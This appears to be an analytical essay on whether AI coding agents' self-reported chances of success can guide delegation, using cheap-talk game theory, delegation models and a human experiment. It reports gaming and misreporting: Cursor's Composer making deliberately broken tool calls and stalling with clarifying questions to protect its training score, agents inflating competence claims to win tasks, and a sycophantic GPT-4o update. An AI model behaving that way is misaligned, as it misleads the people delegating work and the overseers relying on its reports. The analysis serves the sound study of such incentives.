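# When an AI agent's claims about its own competence can guide delegation

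## The delegation decision and what a competence report is worth

A software engineer with a feature to add can write it herself or hand it to a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model to read, edit and run code with little supervision. Handing it over costs less, but the agent may fail. Before choosing, she can ask the agent how likely it is to finish the job, and it will give a figure such as 90%. Whether that figure should influence her decision depends on what it measures and what the agent stands to gain by giving it.

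Some products already work this way. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced that Devin, the company's coding agent, would rate its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after drawing up a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. In Cognition's current documentation, green means Devin can do the job alone, yellow means it has questions, and red means "best assigned to a human engineer". A team can also have a green rating start the work automatically, without anyone considering the rating first.

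Economists call the two parties principal and agent. Here, the principal is the person or system that decides whether to hand over a task, and the agent is the AI system that would do the task and that reports on its own ability. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), for example, applies the terms to systems in which one language model splits up a job and assigns the pieces to others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also counts the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, but the engineer's decision is only whether to give a particular task to a particular agent.

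A competence report is an agent's statement, made before it starts work, of how likely it is to succeed on a task or a kind of task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) calls this in-advance confidence and separates it from after-the-fact confidence, which is a model's confidence in an answer it has already produced. By default, a competence report is also what economists call cheap talk, a message that takes no effort to send, binds nobody, and can't be checked when the decision is made. An agent can print "90%" as easily as "30%", and the principal sees the outcome that would test the number only after she has committed herself.

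### The break-even chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore treats performance on a query as a success rate. Likewise, p, the agent's true chance of success, is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent tried the task many times.

The payoffs follow Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, who model a user and an agent of just this kind. Success is worth r to the principal. Doing the task herself costs her e in effort and always works, so it leaves her with r − e. Delegating costs a fee c, smaller than e, which she pays whether or not the agent succeeds; on average it leaves her with rp − c. The two are equal when

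rp − c = r − e, which gives p* = 1 − (e − c)/r.

She should delegate only if the chance of success is above p*, the break-even point. Delegating saves her e − c, and dividing that by r gives the largest risk of failure the saving can offset. With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, she saves 3, which offsets a 30% risk of failure, so p* = 0.7.

The formula assumes that a failed task is lost. If the engineer can spot the failure and write the feature herself afterwards, failure costs her only the fee, and the break-even chance drops to c/e, or 0.25 with the same numbers. If a botched change does damage that costs another 5 to repair, it rises to 0.8. The value of an honest number to her therefore depends a good deal on what happens after a failure, which the agent may know nothing about.

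### What a truthful report adds

Suppose half of the engineer's tasks are easy for the agent (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.3), and that she cannot tell which is which. Her average payoff per task depends on her policy:

| Policy | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always delegate | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Delegate when a truthful report gives p = 0.9 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

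Without a report, she does every task herself because the agent's average chance of success, 0.6, is below the 0.7 needed to justify delegating. With a truthful report, she delegates the easy half and averages 7 per task instead of 6, so the report is worth 1 per task.

All of that gain comes from tasks on which the report changes what she does. Information is decision-relevant when it raises the principal's expected payoff by changing her decision in at least some cases, and even a true report may not be. If the hard tasks had p = 0.8 instead of 0.3, she would delegate everything with or without the report, and it would be worth nothing. Someone who could foresee the outcome of each attempt, not just its probability, would earn her 7.8, so honest probabilities give her a gain of 1 out of a possible 1.8.

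The value of a report depends on its calibration and its discrimination, which people often confuse. A report is calibrated if its stated chances match observed frequencies, so that tasks rated 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the reports separate the tasks the agent will complete from those it will fail. An agent that answered "60%" to every request in the example would have perfect calibration and no discrimination, and the engineer would learn nothing from it. An agent that answered "95%" on easy tasks and "75%" on hard ones would be poorly calibrated but would separate them as well as the truthful agent does. An engineer who believed those numbers would delegate everything and end up with 5, which is worse than having no agent. An engineer who had worked out how often tasks rated "75%" actually succeed would get the full 7.

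The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random reports score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1. The truthful report in the example scores only 0.81, because the agent fails one in ten easy tasks and succeeds at three in ten hard ones. Greater honesty or better knowledge of p would not raise this score.

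Cognition found that sessions rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to end in a merged pull request, a proposed code change that the project accepts. The ratings therefore discriminate between sessions more and less likely to succeed, but the engineer needs the actual success rates to decide whether to delegate. If green sessions succeeded 80% of the time and red ones 40%, her break-even chance would lie between the two rates, and she should delegate only on green. If the rates were 60% and 30%, both would be below her break-even chance, and she shouldn't delegate even on green.

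### Not knowing and not saying

A competence report can fail because the agent cannot tell its easy tasks from its hard ones, or because it can tell them apart but reports something else.

Suppose first that the agent labels tasks easy or hard and, out of ignorance, mislabels a third of each kind. Tasks it labels "easy" then succeed 70% of the time (two thirds at 0.9, one third at 0.3). That is exactly p*, so the report is worth nothing, even though its AUROC is still about 0.60. A report can therefore do better than chance and leave the principal no better off. Barkan and colleagues found that models are overconfident but that most of them discriminate better than chance, which does not by itself show that their reports would improve delegation.

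Now suppose the agent sorts tasks perfectly but calls half of its hard tasks easy. This is inflation, which means reporting a higher chance of success than the agent itself estimates. Under-reporting means reporting a lower one. Out of 100 tasks, the "easy" label now covers 50 easy ones and 25 hard ones, and the agent again succeeds on 70% of them.

An engineer who delegates only the tasks labeled "easy" would observe the same success rate with either agent. Tasks labeled "hard" would distinguish the two, since half of them would succeed for the ignorant agent and only 30% for the inflating one, but she never delegates those. She can see how often each agent uses the label "easy", which is half the time for the ignorant agent and three quarters for the inflating one, but that helps only if she already knows the true mix of easy and hard tasks.

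Better training in self-assessment may help an agent that does not know its limits, but it does nothing for one that already has an accurate estimate and reports a different number. To separate the two cases, Arghal and colleagues told a model its true chance of success before asking for a report, so ignorance could not explain any gap between the report and the true chance.

What it means for a language model to "know" its chances is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on the model's state before it starts its answer. The probes could predict whether the model would succeed on mathematics and coding problems, so a model can contain information about p that it never states. That doesn't mean the model is concealing the information, because a probe is trained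 on records of past successes and failures and may pick up a pattern that the model has no way of putting into words. Cases like this, where a model has the information but can't report it, are probably common.

### Where an agent's stake comes from

A human contractor exaggerates her competence because she wants the job, but it is less obvious why software would. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, the agent receives the fee c whenever the principal delegates, whatever the outcome, and nothing otherwise. They add that this motive to win delegation "need not be malicious or explicitly designed", and an ordinary commercial system could acquire it in at least a few ways.

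The operator's revenue is the most obvious incentive to overstate an agent's competence. A company that charges by use earns money when customers delegate, including on attempts that fail. Cognition, which sells Devin's work in units, acknowledged that tasks beyond Devin's abilities sometimes waste those units as well as the customer's time. An operator can shape reports through its instructions to the model, further training, or its choice of which version to ship. But customers who pay for failures may leave, which gives the operator a reason not to exaggerate. A red rating that turns work away is evidence that this reason can affect reports.

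Training on human approval can push in the same direction without anyone intending it. Developers commonly tune a model by having people rate its answers, fitting a second model (the reward model) to predict the ratings, and then training the first to score well on the second. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers, whether or not they are correct. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that standard reward models give higher scores to answers that express high confidence. Neither finding is specifically about competence reports, but if "yes, I can do that" gets better ratings than "probably not", training will make the model say it more often.

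Training can also push an agent to avoid work. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its agent Composer on the responses of real users and can ship a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two habits that the agent picked up this way. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. This matters for delegation because the behaviour depended on the likelihood of failure. Something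 in the system tracked p, at least roughly, and training led the agent to use that information to protect its score instead of to warn the user.

A version of a model that overstates its abilities could be chosen for release because users like it, provided they form their opinion before they discover its failures. OpenAI chose a flawed version in a similar way in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's training included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it because users in a small trial liked it.

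An agent is strategic if what it stands to gain from a report shapes that report, whether through choice, training or selection. An agent can be strategic without having conscious wishes. A practical test is whether the report would change if getting the task no longer mattered.

### Doubts about competence and doubts about aims

The engineer might also doubt what the agent is trying to do, and a true report of p would not settle that. Rauba and colleagues use the economists' distinction between adverse selection, where the agent holds private information before the principal delegates, and moral hazard, where the agent takes actions afterwards that the principal cannot observe. A competence report is about the agent's private information and gives no assurance about its later actions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also treats information asymmetry and loyalty as separate problems,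 and doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

Decision theory gives a sharp account of how much trust delegation requires. Suppose first that principal and agent want the same things and differ only in their beliefs. The principal *values* the agent if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting it choose as by taking any option herself. She *totally trusts* it if, on learning that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she too expects X to be at least t:

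E_principal(X | E_agent(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) proved in *Deference Done Better* that the two conditions are equivalent. Total trust is a demanding condition. An agent fails it even by reporting its honest belief of 95% on tasks where the engineer knows the true rate is 90%. She needs far less for her one decision. If the same agent reports 50% on the hard tasks, its numbers are wrong for both kinds of task, but both fall on the correct side of 0.7, so she still collects the full 7.

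*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to agents with different aims. Handing over every decision then requires near-perfect agreement. If the principal prefers one act to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. Handing over a particular kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement. People use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more to them than what they lose from the difference in aims. The fee c is a similar small misalignment, since the engineer would like to pay it only for tasks that succeed and the agent, in the model, collects it either way. In the example, that conflict can distort only what the agent reports, because once it has the task, it succeeds with probability p whatever it said.

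## When a costless claim tells the principal nothing

A fee that the agent collects whether or not it succeeds can be enough to make its reports worthless. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a firm placing a new employee, Sally, in one of two jobs. The firm wants her in the demanding job only if her ability is high, and only Sally knows whether it is. If the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her performance, she prefers that job whatever her ability. She will therefore claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. A coding agent that earns c whenever the engineer hands it a task, and nothing otherwise, is in Sally's position.

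A more detailed claim would not help. The same argument would apply if the agent gave a percentage to two decimal places or wrote a page about its experience with similar code.

### Why every message must win the task equally often

Suppose a strategic agent knows its true chance of success, p, and sends one message, m, about one task. The principal reads m and delegates with probability q(m). The two are in equilibrium if neither could gain by changing its own policy while the other's stayed the same. In equilibrium, the principal knows how the agent's messages relate to p and makes the best decision she can after each one.

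The agent's expected earnings from sending m are

c × q(m).

The agent's chance of success does not appear in this expression, so an agent that will almost certainly fail ranks the messages exactly as one that will almost certainly succeed. If the agent got the task nine times in ten by sending "high" and only twice in ten by sending "low", it would always send "high". All the messages the agent does send must therefore lead to the same probability of delegation.

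The principal then gains nothing from reading them, whatever that common probability is:

- If she never delegates, the expected chance of success must be at or below p* after every message. The average over all tasks is then at or below p* as well, so she would have declined without reading anything.
- If she always delegates, the expected chance must be at or above p* after every message, and she would have delegated without reading anything.
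- If she delegates some of the time, she must be indifferent after every message. The expected chance is then exactly p* each time, and both options leave her with r − e.

In every case the principal earns the larger of r − e and rp̄ − c, where p̄ is the average chance of success over all tasks. She would earn the same if the agent could not communicate.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study the general case of a sender whose preferences do not depend on the facts it reports, such as a salesperson on commission or a politician who wants to win an election. They prove that every message such a sender uses in equilibrium gives it the same payoff. In one of their examples, a think tank wants a lawmaker to pass a reform, whatever the reform's merits. With a single reform on the table, neither side can do better than with no advice. With two or more, the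 think tank can sometimes give useful advice about which to pass, so the negative result depends on the principal having only a yes-or-no decision.

The result can hold even when the reports carry some information. Suppose half the engineer's tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent says "high" on 80% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If all the tasks were run, those labeled "high" would succeed 64% of the time and those labeled "low" 50%, giving an AUROC of about 0.56, which is better than chance. But both success rates are below the engineer's break-even chance of 0.7, so she declines either way and earns 6, the same as she would without the reports. The agent earns nothing whichever word it uses, so it has no reason to change how it reports.

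This arrangement works only because the agent can be sure she will decline. Suppose it deals with many engineers and cannot tell how much effort the work would take each of them. An engineer whose effort would be 5 instead of 4 has a break-even chance of 0.6, so she would accept at 64% and refuse at 50%. The agent would now win more tasks by saying "high" than "low", so it would always say "high". When the agent is unsure of p* in this way, all the messages it uses must imply the same average chance of success. Zhang and Bayer (2022), in *Delegation based on cheap talk*, prove a version of this for applicants who do not know how good the delegator is at the task herself.

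### What the principal loses

An agent that calls every task "high" leaves the engineer where she was without a report, doing everything herself and earning 6 instead of 7. If 80% of her tasks were easy, the agent's average chance of success would be 0.78. She would delegate everything and earn 6.8, compared with 7.6 under truthful reports. The same calculation for other mixes of tasks gives:

| Share of easy tasks | Average chance of success | Best policy without information | Payoff | Payoff with truthful reports | Loss |
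|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | Decline | 6 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.60 | Decline | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 67% | 0.70 | Either | 6 | 7.33 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 0.78 | Delegate | 6.8 | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.87 | Delegate | 7.7 | 7.9 | 0.2 |

The principal loses the most from empty reports when the agent's average chance of success equals p*, because she then has the least basis for deciding whether to delegate. She loses little if the agent is nearly always competent or nearly always incompetent at its tasks, because her default policy is then right for most of them.

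The agent can also lose when the principal can't believe its claims. If half the tasks are easy, it earns nothing, whereas a credible agent would earn its fee on half of them. If 80% are easy, the agent does better without credibility, because it gets every task instead of only 80% of them. An operator therefore has a reason to make its agent's reports credible mainly when customers would otherwise turn the agent away.

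An operator that could bind the agent to a reporting rule in advance, in a way customers could verify, might not choose the truthful one. When half the tasks are easy, the most profitable rule is the inflation described earlier, where the agent reports "high" for every easy task and half of the hard ones. The engineer is then just willing to accept tasks labeled "high", so the agent wins 75% of the tasks instead of 50%, and she still earns only 6. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, except in knife-edge cases, a sender that cannot get its ideal outcome through talk alone would gain from this kind of commitment. Commitment makes reports believable, but whether the principal benefits depends on the rule.

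### The assumptions behind the result

The proof works only if lying carries no penalty, so that the agent's earnings, c × q(m), depend on the message only through the chance of winning the task. If an agent that reported "high" and then failed had to pay a fine or forfeit a deposit or part of its fee, a weak agent would expect to lose more by reporting "high" than a strong one would, and the two might choose different messages. A payment for accurate reports or a disposition against lying acquired in training could have a similar effect.

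The proof also assumes that nobody checks the claim. A test or credential that the principal can inspect before she decides gives her evidence that does not depend on the agent's word. Checking afterwards helps only if the result has consequences for the agent, such as a penalty or the loss of future work. An agent hired for a single task has no future work to lose, but over a series of tasks it might give up a fee today to protect a reputation that is worth money to it later.

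Every agent in the proof is strategic. If some agents report truthfully regardless of what they stand to gain or lose, the task is more likely to be easy when an agent reports "high", and the principal may be right to act on that report. Arghal and colleagues include honest agents in their model for this reason, though in its final round the strategic agents still always say "high" if doing so wins them the task.

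The last assumption is that the agent's stake does not depend on its ability. Sobel (2007) states in *Signaling Games* that, in general, costless messages can influence the outcome only if different types of sender have different preferences over what the receiver does. An agent that lost more from a failure than it gained from the fee would want the engineer to keep the hard tasks, so it would have a reason to identify them. It could also have a reason to say what it does well if the principal were choosing among several jobs for it and it benefited more from the one that suited it.

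### Why babbling proves little by itself

In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, the agent's messages are unrelated to the truth and the principal ignores them. Such an equilibrium always exists when messages are costless. If the principal ignores every message, the agent gains nothing by making its messages informative, and if the messages are uninformative, she is right to ignore them. As Sobel points out, this holds even if the two have identical interests.

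A costless claim can still be informative. A babbling equilibrium, in which nobody listens, shows only that communication can fail. The result for the fee-collecting agent is much stronger because it holds in every equilibrium. Anyone who dismisses a particular competence report as cheap talk has to show that the agent would gain from making the same report if it were false.

Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium "absurd" in cases where the speaker has no reason to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of "my ability is high" and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, rather than treating it as meaningless. Farrell and Rabin think communication can fail because the listener doesn't believe the speaker, but should not fail because the listener doesn't understand plain words. Language models learn from human text, so the words in their reports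 also have established meanings.

An agent that starts from nothing might still get stuck in babbling during training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 comparison of game theory and reinforcement learning, says that game theorists ask whether an informative code would sustain itself, while reinforcement-learning researchers ask whether training would find one. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied both questions with a simple learning algorithm as the adviser. The algorithm observed one of 21 possible states, sent a message, and gradually came to favor messages that had earned high rewards, while the listener made the best use of whatever it sent. When the two had the same interests, the algorithm abandoned babbling in every simulated run and reached a code that captured at least 98% of the possible benefit. Small accidents were enough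 to start the process. If the algorithm happened to send one message slightly more often in a particular state, the listener's response to that message suited the state slightly better, which rewarded the algorithm for using the message that way again.

They also tried an adviser that always wanted a somewhat higher action than the listener did. Its code never stabilized, yet it conveyed more information than any equilibrium would allow, which is a reason to be cautious about applying equilibrium results to trained systems. But this adviser still wanted a higher action when the state was higher, so its messages had some natural connection to the truth. An agent that collects the same fee on every task has no such preference. If "high" wins more work, training on fees alone rewards the agent for saying it on hard tasks as much as on easy ones.

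### Several agents competing for one task

The same argument applies when agents compete for a task, so competition does not make their claims informative. Each agent cares about its chance of winning, averaged over what its rivals might say. If one message gave it a better chance than another, it would send that message whatever its ability. Zhang and Bayer prove the result for two applicants whose abilities are independent. The principal can do no better than choose using what she knew beforehand.

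Competition does make the missing information more valuable to the engineer. Suppose two agents are available, and each independently has a 50% chance of finding a given task easy. With truthful reports, she would have a suitable agent for 75% of her tasks and earn 7.5 on average. With empty reports, she still earns 6. Adding the second agent raises the value of truthful reports from 1 to 1.5, but it doesn't make either agent more honest.

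A principal who takes the claims at face value does even worse. If she always picks the agent with the highest stated chance of success, an agent that always claims 95% will take all the work from a truthful rival that never claims more than 90%. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that software that distributes tasks among AI agents according to their self-declared quality gives them a reason to exaggerate and steers work toward the most dishonest of them. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) argues that public directories in which agents describe their own skills create the same incentive.

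Actual language models may respond to competition less sharply than this. *EAIR* (2026) tested language-model agents in business settings. Under competitive bidding, a generalist agent described its capabilities more assertively in 12 of 30 episodes and less assertively in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The proof for several agents fails if they have information about each other's chances. Suppose the difficulty lies in the task itself, both agents can see it, and the engineer delegates only when both say "high". On a hard task, an agent that expects its rival to say "low" gains nothing by saying "high", so truthful reporting is an equilibrium. Sobel discusses models of this kind, in which a receiver compares the reports of two senders who know the same thing. But the arrangement is fragile. As long as the engineer kept to her rule, both agents would earn more if both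 always said "high", and two copies of the same model might do that without coordinating.

### An experiment with human applicants

Zhang and Bayer tested the prediction on about 340 people in Adelaide, most of them university students. Everyone first spent seven minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers, earning one Australian dollar per correct sum. The experimenters then put them into groups of one delegator and two applicants. The delegator could keep her own first-round score or replace it with one applicant's score from a second round, still to come. If she chose an applicant, she paid that applicant a four-dollar bonus. Everyone earned the same rate per correct sum in the second round, so the chosen applicant had no reason to slack off.

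Before she decided, the applicants sent her messages about their first-round performance. Nobody checked these, and each group played only once. The bonus was the same whatever the applicant's ability, so in theory the messages should have been unrelated to performance. The experiment had three versions, in which applicants claimed an exact score (Number), chose a range four sums wide (Interval), or wrote anything they liked in up to 400 characters (Text).

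The messages were highly informative. Almost half of the applicants in the Number version told the exact truth, and most of those who lied exaggerated modestly. The rank correlation between claimed and actual performance was 0.82 for numbers and 0.76 for intervals. In the Text version, 31 of 65 applicants stated a score. Another 11 wrote nothing relevant, and they averaged only 9.5 correct sums, against 13.5 for the others. Some people had declined to be considered, and several of the weaker ones explained that they would rather stay silent than lie.

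Delegators used this information more in some versions than in others. The researchers counted a claim as promising if, taken at face value, it was high enough to cover the bonus. In the Number version, promising claims had no detectable effect on whether people delegated, which depended on how they thought their own score compared with everyone else's. In the Interval version, two promising claims raised the probability of delegation by 47 percentage points, and in the Text version a single one raised it by 68. Zhang and Bayer conclude that claims in the Number version conveyed no information. Their results on which applicant got the task are less clear. Sending the highest promising claim raised an applicant's chances by about 21 percentage points in the Number version and by a similar amount in the Interval version. Each version had at most 39 delegators, so the contrast between numbers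 and intervals is uncertain.

To measure efficiency, they divided the score each delegator ended up with by the best score available in the group:

| Version | Without delegation | Actual result | With full information | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.641 | 0.728 | 0.966 | 27% |
| Interval | 0.690 | 0.814 | 0.984 | 42% |
| Text | 0.713 | 0.843 | 0.946 | 56% |

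The "full information" column describes delegators who know every score and delegate only when it benefits them. The actual results were 11.8% higher in the Interval version than in the Number version, and 15.8% higher in the Text version. The Interval and Text groups would have been 7.6% and 11.2% ahead even if nobody had delegated, so much of that difference is unrelated to messages. The last column adjusts for these different starting points, and the order of the three versions stays the same.

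Even so, the whole gain can't be attributed to the messages. People averaged 13 correct sums in the first round and 16 in the second, so a delegator with a poor score could have expected to benefit from picking an applicant at random. No version of the experiment let people delegate without receiving messages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from delegation alone.

The informative messages are harder to explain away, and they cast doubt on the assumption that lying has no downside for the liar. Many people seem to dislike lying. Zhang and Bayer cite an analysis of 90 earlier experiments in which participants gave up, on average, about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. An AI agent would be similarly reluctant only if its training made it so. The applicants here also made only one claim each, so they couldn't learn what worked, whereas an agent trained on thousands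 of delegation decisions would have many chances to learn that claiming "high" wins the task.

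## When a costless claim tells the principal something

Sally could not convince the firm of her ability because she wanted the demanding job whether or not she could do it well. Farrell and Rabin also describe a Sally who wants the job that suits her, and in that case the firm can take her word. With high ability she would enjoy the demanding job and be bored in the other one. With low ability she would find the demanding job stressful and the other one manageable. In each cell, Sally's payoff comes first and the firm's second:

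| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The firm initially thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. If it heard nothing from her, it would give her the undemanding job, which earns it 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. If she tells the truth and the firm acts on it, that raises its average to 2. She has no reason to mislead the firm, because it would then give her a job worth 0 to her.

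For the Sally who always wants the demanding job, only one entry changes, her payoff from doing that job badly:

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

A low-ability Sally would now gain 1 by making the firm believe her ability is high. The firm therefore can't act on a claim of high ability, and Sally gets the undemanding job whatever she says. This leaves a high-ability Sally with 0 instead of 2, even though only a low-ability Sally has a reason to lie.

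Farrell and Rabin call an ability level self-signaling if Sally wants the firm to think she has it exactly when she has it. Both levels are self-signaling in the first table, and neither is in the second.

The coding agent's fee puts it in the second table, but a cost of failure could move it to the first. Suppose the agent loses an amount k whenever it fails, perhaps because its operator pays for the wasted computing. With a fee of 1, its expected earnings are 1 − 0.7k from a hard task and 1 − 0.1k from an easy one. If k is between about 1.43 and 10, the agent gains only by taking easy tasks, so the engineer can believe its claims. Its messages are still cheap talk, since k does not depend on them.

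Real tasks come in more than two grades of difficulty, so the agent's interests are unlikely to match the principal's exactly. With k = 2, the agent wants every task on which its chance of success is above 0.5, while she wants to delegate only above 0.7. If all values of p are equally likely, the agent succeeds on 75% of the tasks it asks for. That is above her threshold, so she should grant its requests even though she would rather keep some of those tasks. Her average payoff is then 6.25, compared with 6 if she ignores the agent and 6.45 if it reports truthfully.

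### Why partial agreement produces vague reports

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey when its interests differ from the listener's by a limited amount. Their model suits a decision with many possible answers. Suppose the engineer has to choose the agent's scope of autonomy, from 0, where she approves every edit, to 1, where it can merge its own code. The agent's competence p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The best scope for the engineer is p, and the best scope for the agent is p + b. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen scope and their own best scope.

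An exact report can't be credible here. If the engineer took the agent's number at face value, the agent would overstate its competence by b. If she subtracted b to correct for this, the agent would overstate it by 2b. But Farrell and Rabin point out that a claim can be meaningful without being precise. If the engineer recognizes only a few broad grades of competence, the next grade up may bring far more autonomy than the agent wants, in which case the agent will report its true grade.

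Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium works like this. The agent in effect reports only which of several intervals contains its competence. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and corrected them; the theorem stands.)

The lengths of the intervals follow from the agent's incentives. Call the boundaries a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. When the engineer learns only that p lies in a certain interval, she grants the midpoint. An agent whose competence is exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighboring grades. If it preferred the higher grade, agents just below the boundary would claim that grade too. The scope it wants, aᵢ + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints:

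aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

Each grade's interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so the engineer can estimate the agent's competence more precisely when the agent gives itself a low grade than when it gives itself a high one.

This growth limits the number of grades. If the first interval has length x, then N intervals have a total length of Nx + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, the maximum number of intervals is the largest N for which

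2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.12, the left side is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so there can be at most two intervals. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. An agent with competence below 0.26 reports "low" and gets a scope of 0.13, and any other agent reports "high" and gets 0.63. An agent at 0.26 has an ideal scope of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. An agent at 0.2 has an ideal scope of 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, so it reports "low".

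As b grows, the boundary between the two grades moves down, reaching zero at b = 0.25. At that value and above, the principal learns nothing from the agent's message, even though both sides still agree that a more competent agent should have more autonomy.

Babbling also remains an equilibrium at b = 0.12, but both sides are better off with two grades. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives a further reason to expect the more informative outcome. It proposes a condition called "no incentive to separate", under which the least competent agent must not prefer revealing its competence to accepting the scope it gets in equilibrium. Under babbling, an agent with p = 0 gets a scope of 0.5 but wants only 0.12, so it would rather reveal its competence and get a scope of 0. With two grades it gets 0.13, almost exactly what it wants. Under a standard regularity assumption,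 only the equilibrium with the most grades meets this condition.

### Asking the agent or letting it decide

Instead of asking about the agent's competence and then choosing a scope, the engineer could let the agent choose. It would always take b more than she wants, so her loss would be b², or 0.0144 when b = 0.12. If she asks and then decides, she has to guess within whichever interval the agent reports. For a uniform distribution, the expected squared error within an interval is its length squared over 12, and weighting each interval by its length gives

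(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 ≈ 0.035.

If the principal decided without asking the agent, she would lose 1/12, or about 0.083. Asking removes more than half of that loss, but handing over control removes over 80%.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found the same ranking more generally. A principal does better by delegating control to an informed agent than by asking it for information and deciding herself, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. If she keeps control, the agent has to be vague in everything it says, and she loses more from that vagueness than she would from a small, constant bias in the agent's decisions.

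She can do better still by handing over control within limits. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that, when payments are impossible, her best rule is to let the agent choose any scope up to 1 − b. That gives a cap of 0.88 when b = 0.12. The cap affects only agents with competence above 0.76, which would otherwise choose a scope above 0.88. These formulas give the following expected losses for the engineer:

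| b | Grades the agent can convey | Ask once, then decide | Hand over control | Hand over with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Giving the agent full control works better than asking it a single question until b reaches about 0.29, which is past the point where its answers become worthless. With a cap, giving it control remains better until b = 0.5. For a coding agent, the cap could be a permission limit that the agent can't override.

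Dessein found that a principal who delegates a decision but keeps a veto is typically worse off than if she had delegated it outright, unless the conflict between her interests and the agent's is extreme. An agent that knows she can veto its choice has to consider how she will react, which brings back part of the credibility problem that delegation was meant to avoid.

### What the comparison assumes

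The exact figures depend on squared losses and a uniform distribution. Under squared losses, too much autonomy is no worse than too little, which is doubtful for an agent that could delete a database. If too much autonomy does much more harm than too little, the case for handing over control is weaker.

The agent must also rate its own competence accurately. An agent that sincerely rates itself 0.2 too high, and wants 0.12 more scope than its rating justifies, will take 0.32 too much. It behaves like an agent with b = 0.32, and at that level, if the engineer can't impose a cap, she should decide for herself. So honest overconfidence affects this decision the same way as a conflict of interest.

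Both sides must know b, and the agent must want more autonomy when it is more competent. Barton (2022) points out in *Robust Communication* that an agent can't convey anything in this model if it wants as much autonomy as possible regardless of its competence.

The limit at b = 0.25 applies to a single one-way message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a longer conversation can be informative up to b = 1/√8, about 0.354. In one such conversation, the agent first reveals whether its competence is in a middle range. If it isn't, the two sides make a joint random draw that neither can rig, and the result determines whether the agent can say if its competence is low or high. Because the agent dislikes uncertainty about its scope, the risk that the conversation will end early discourages false claims.

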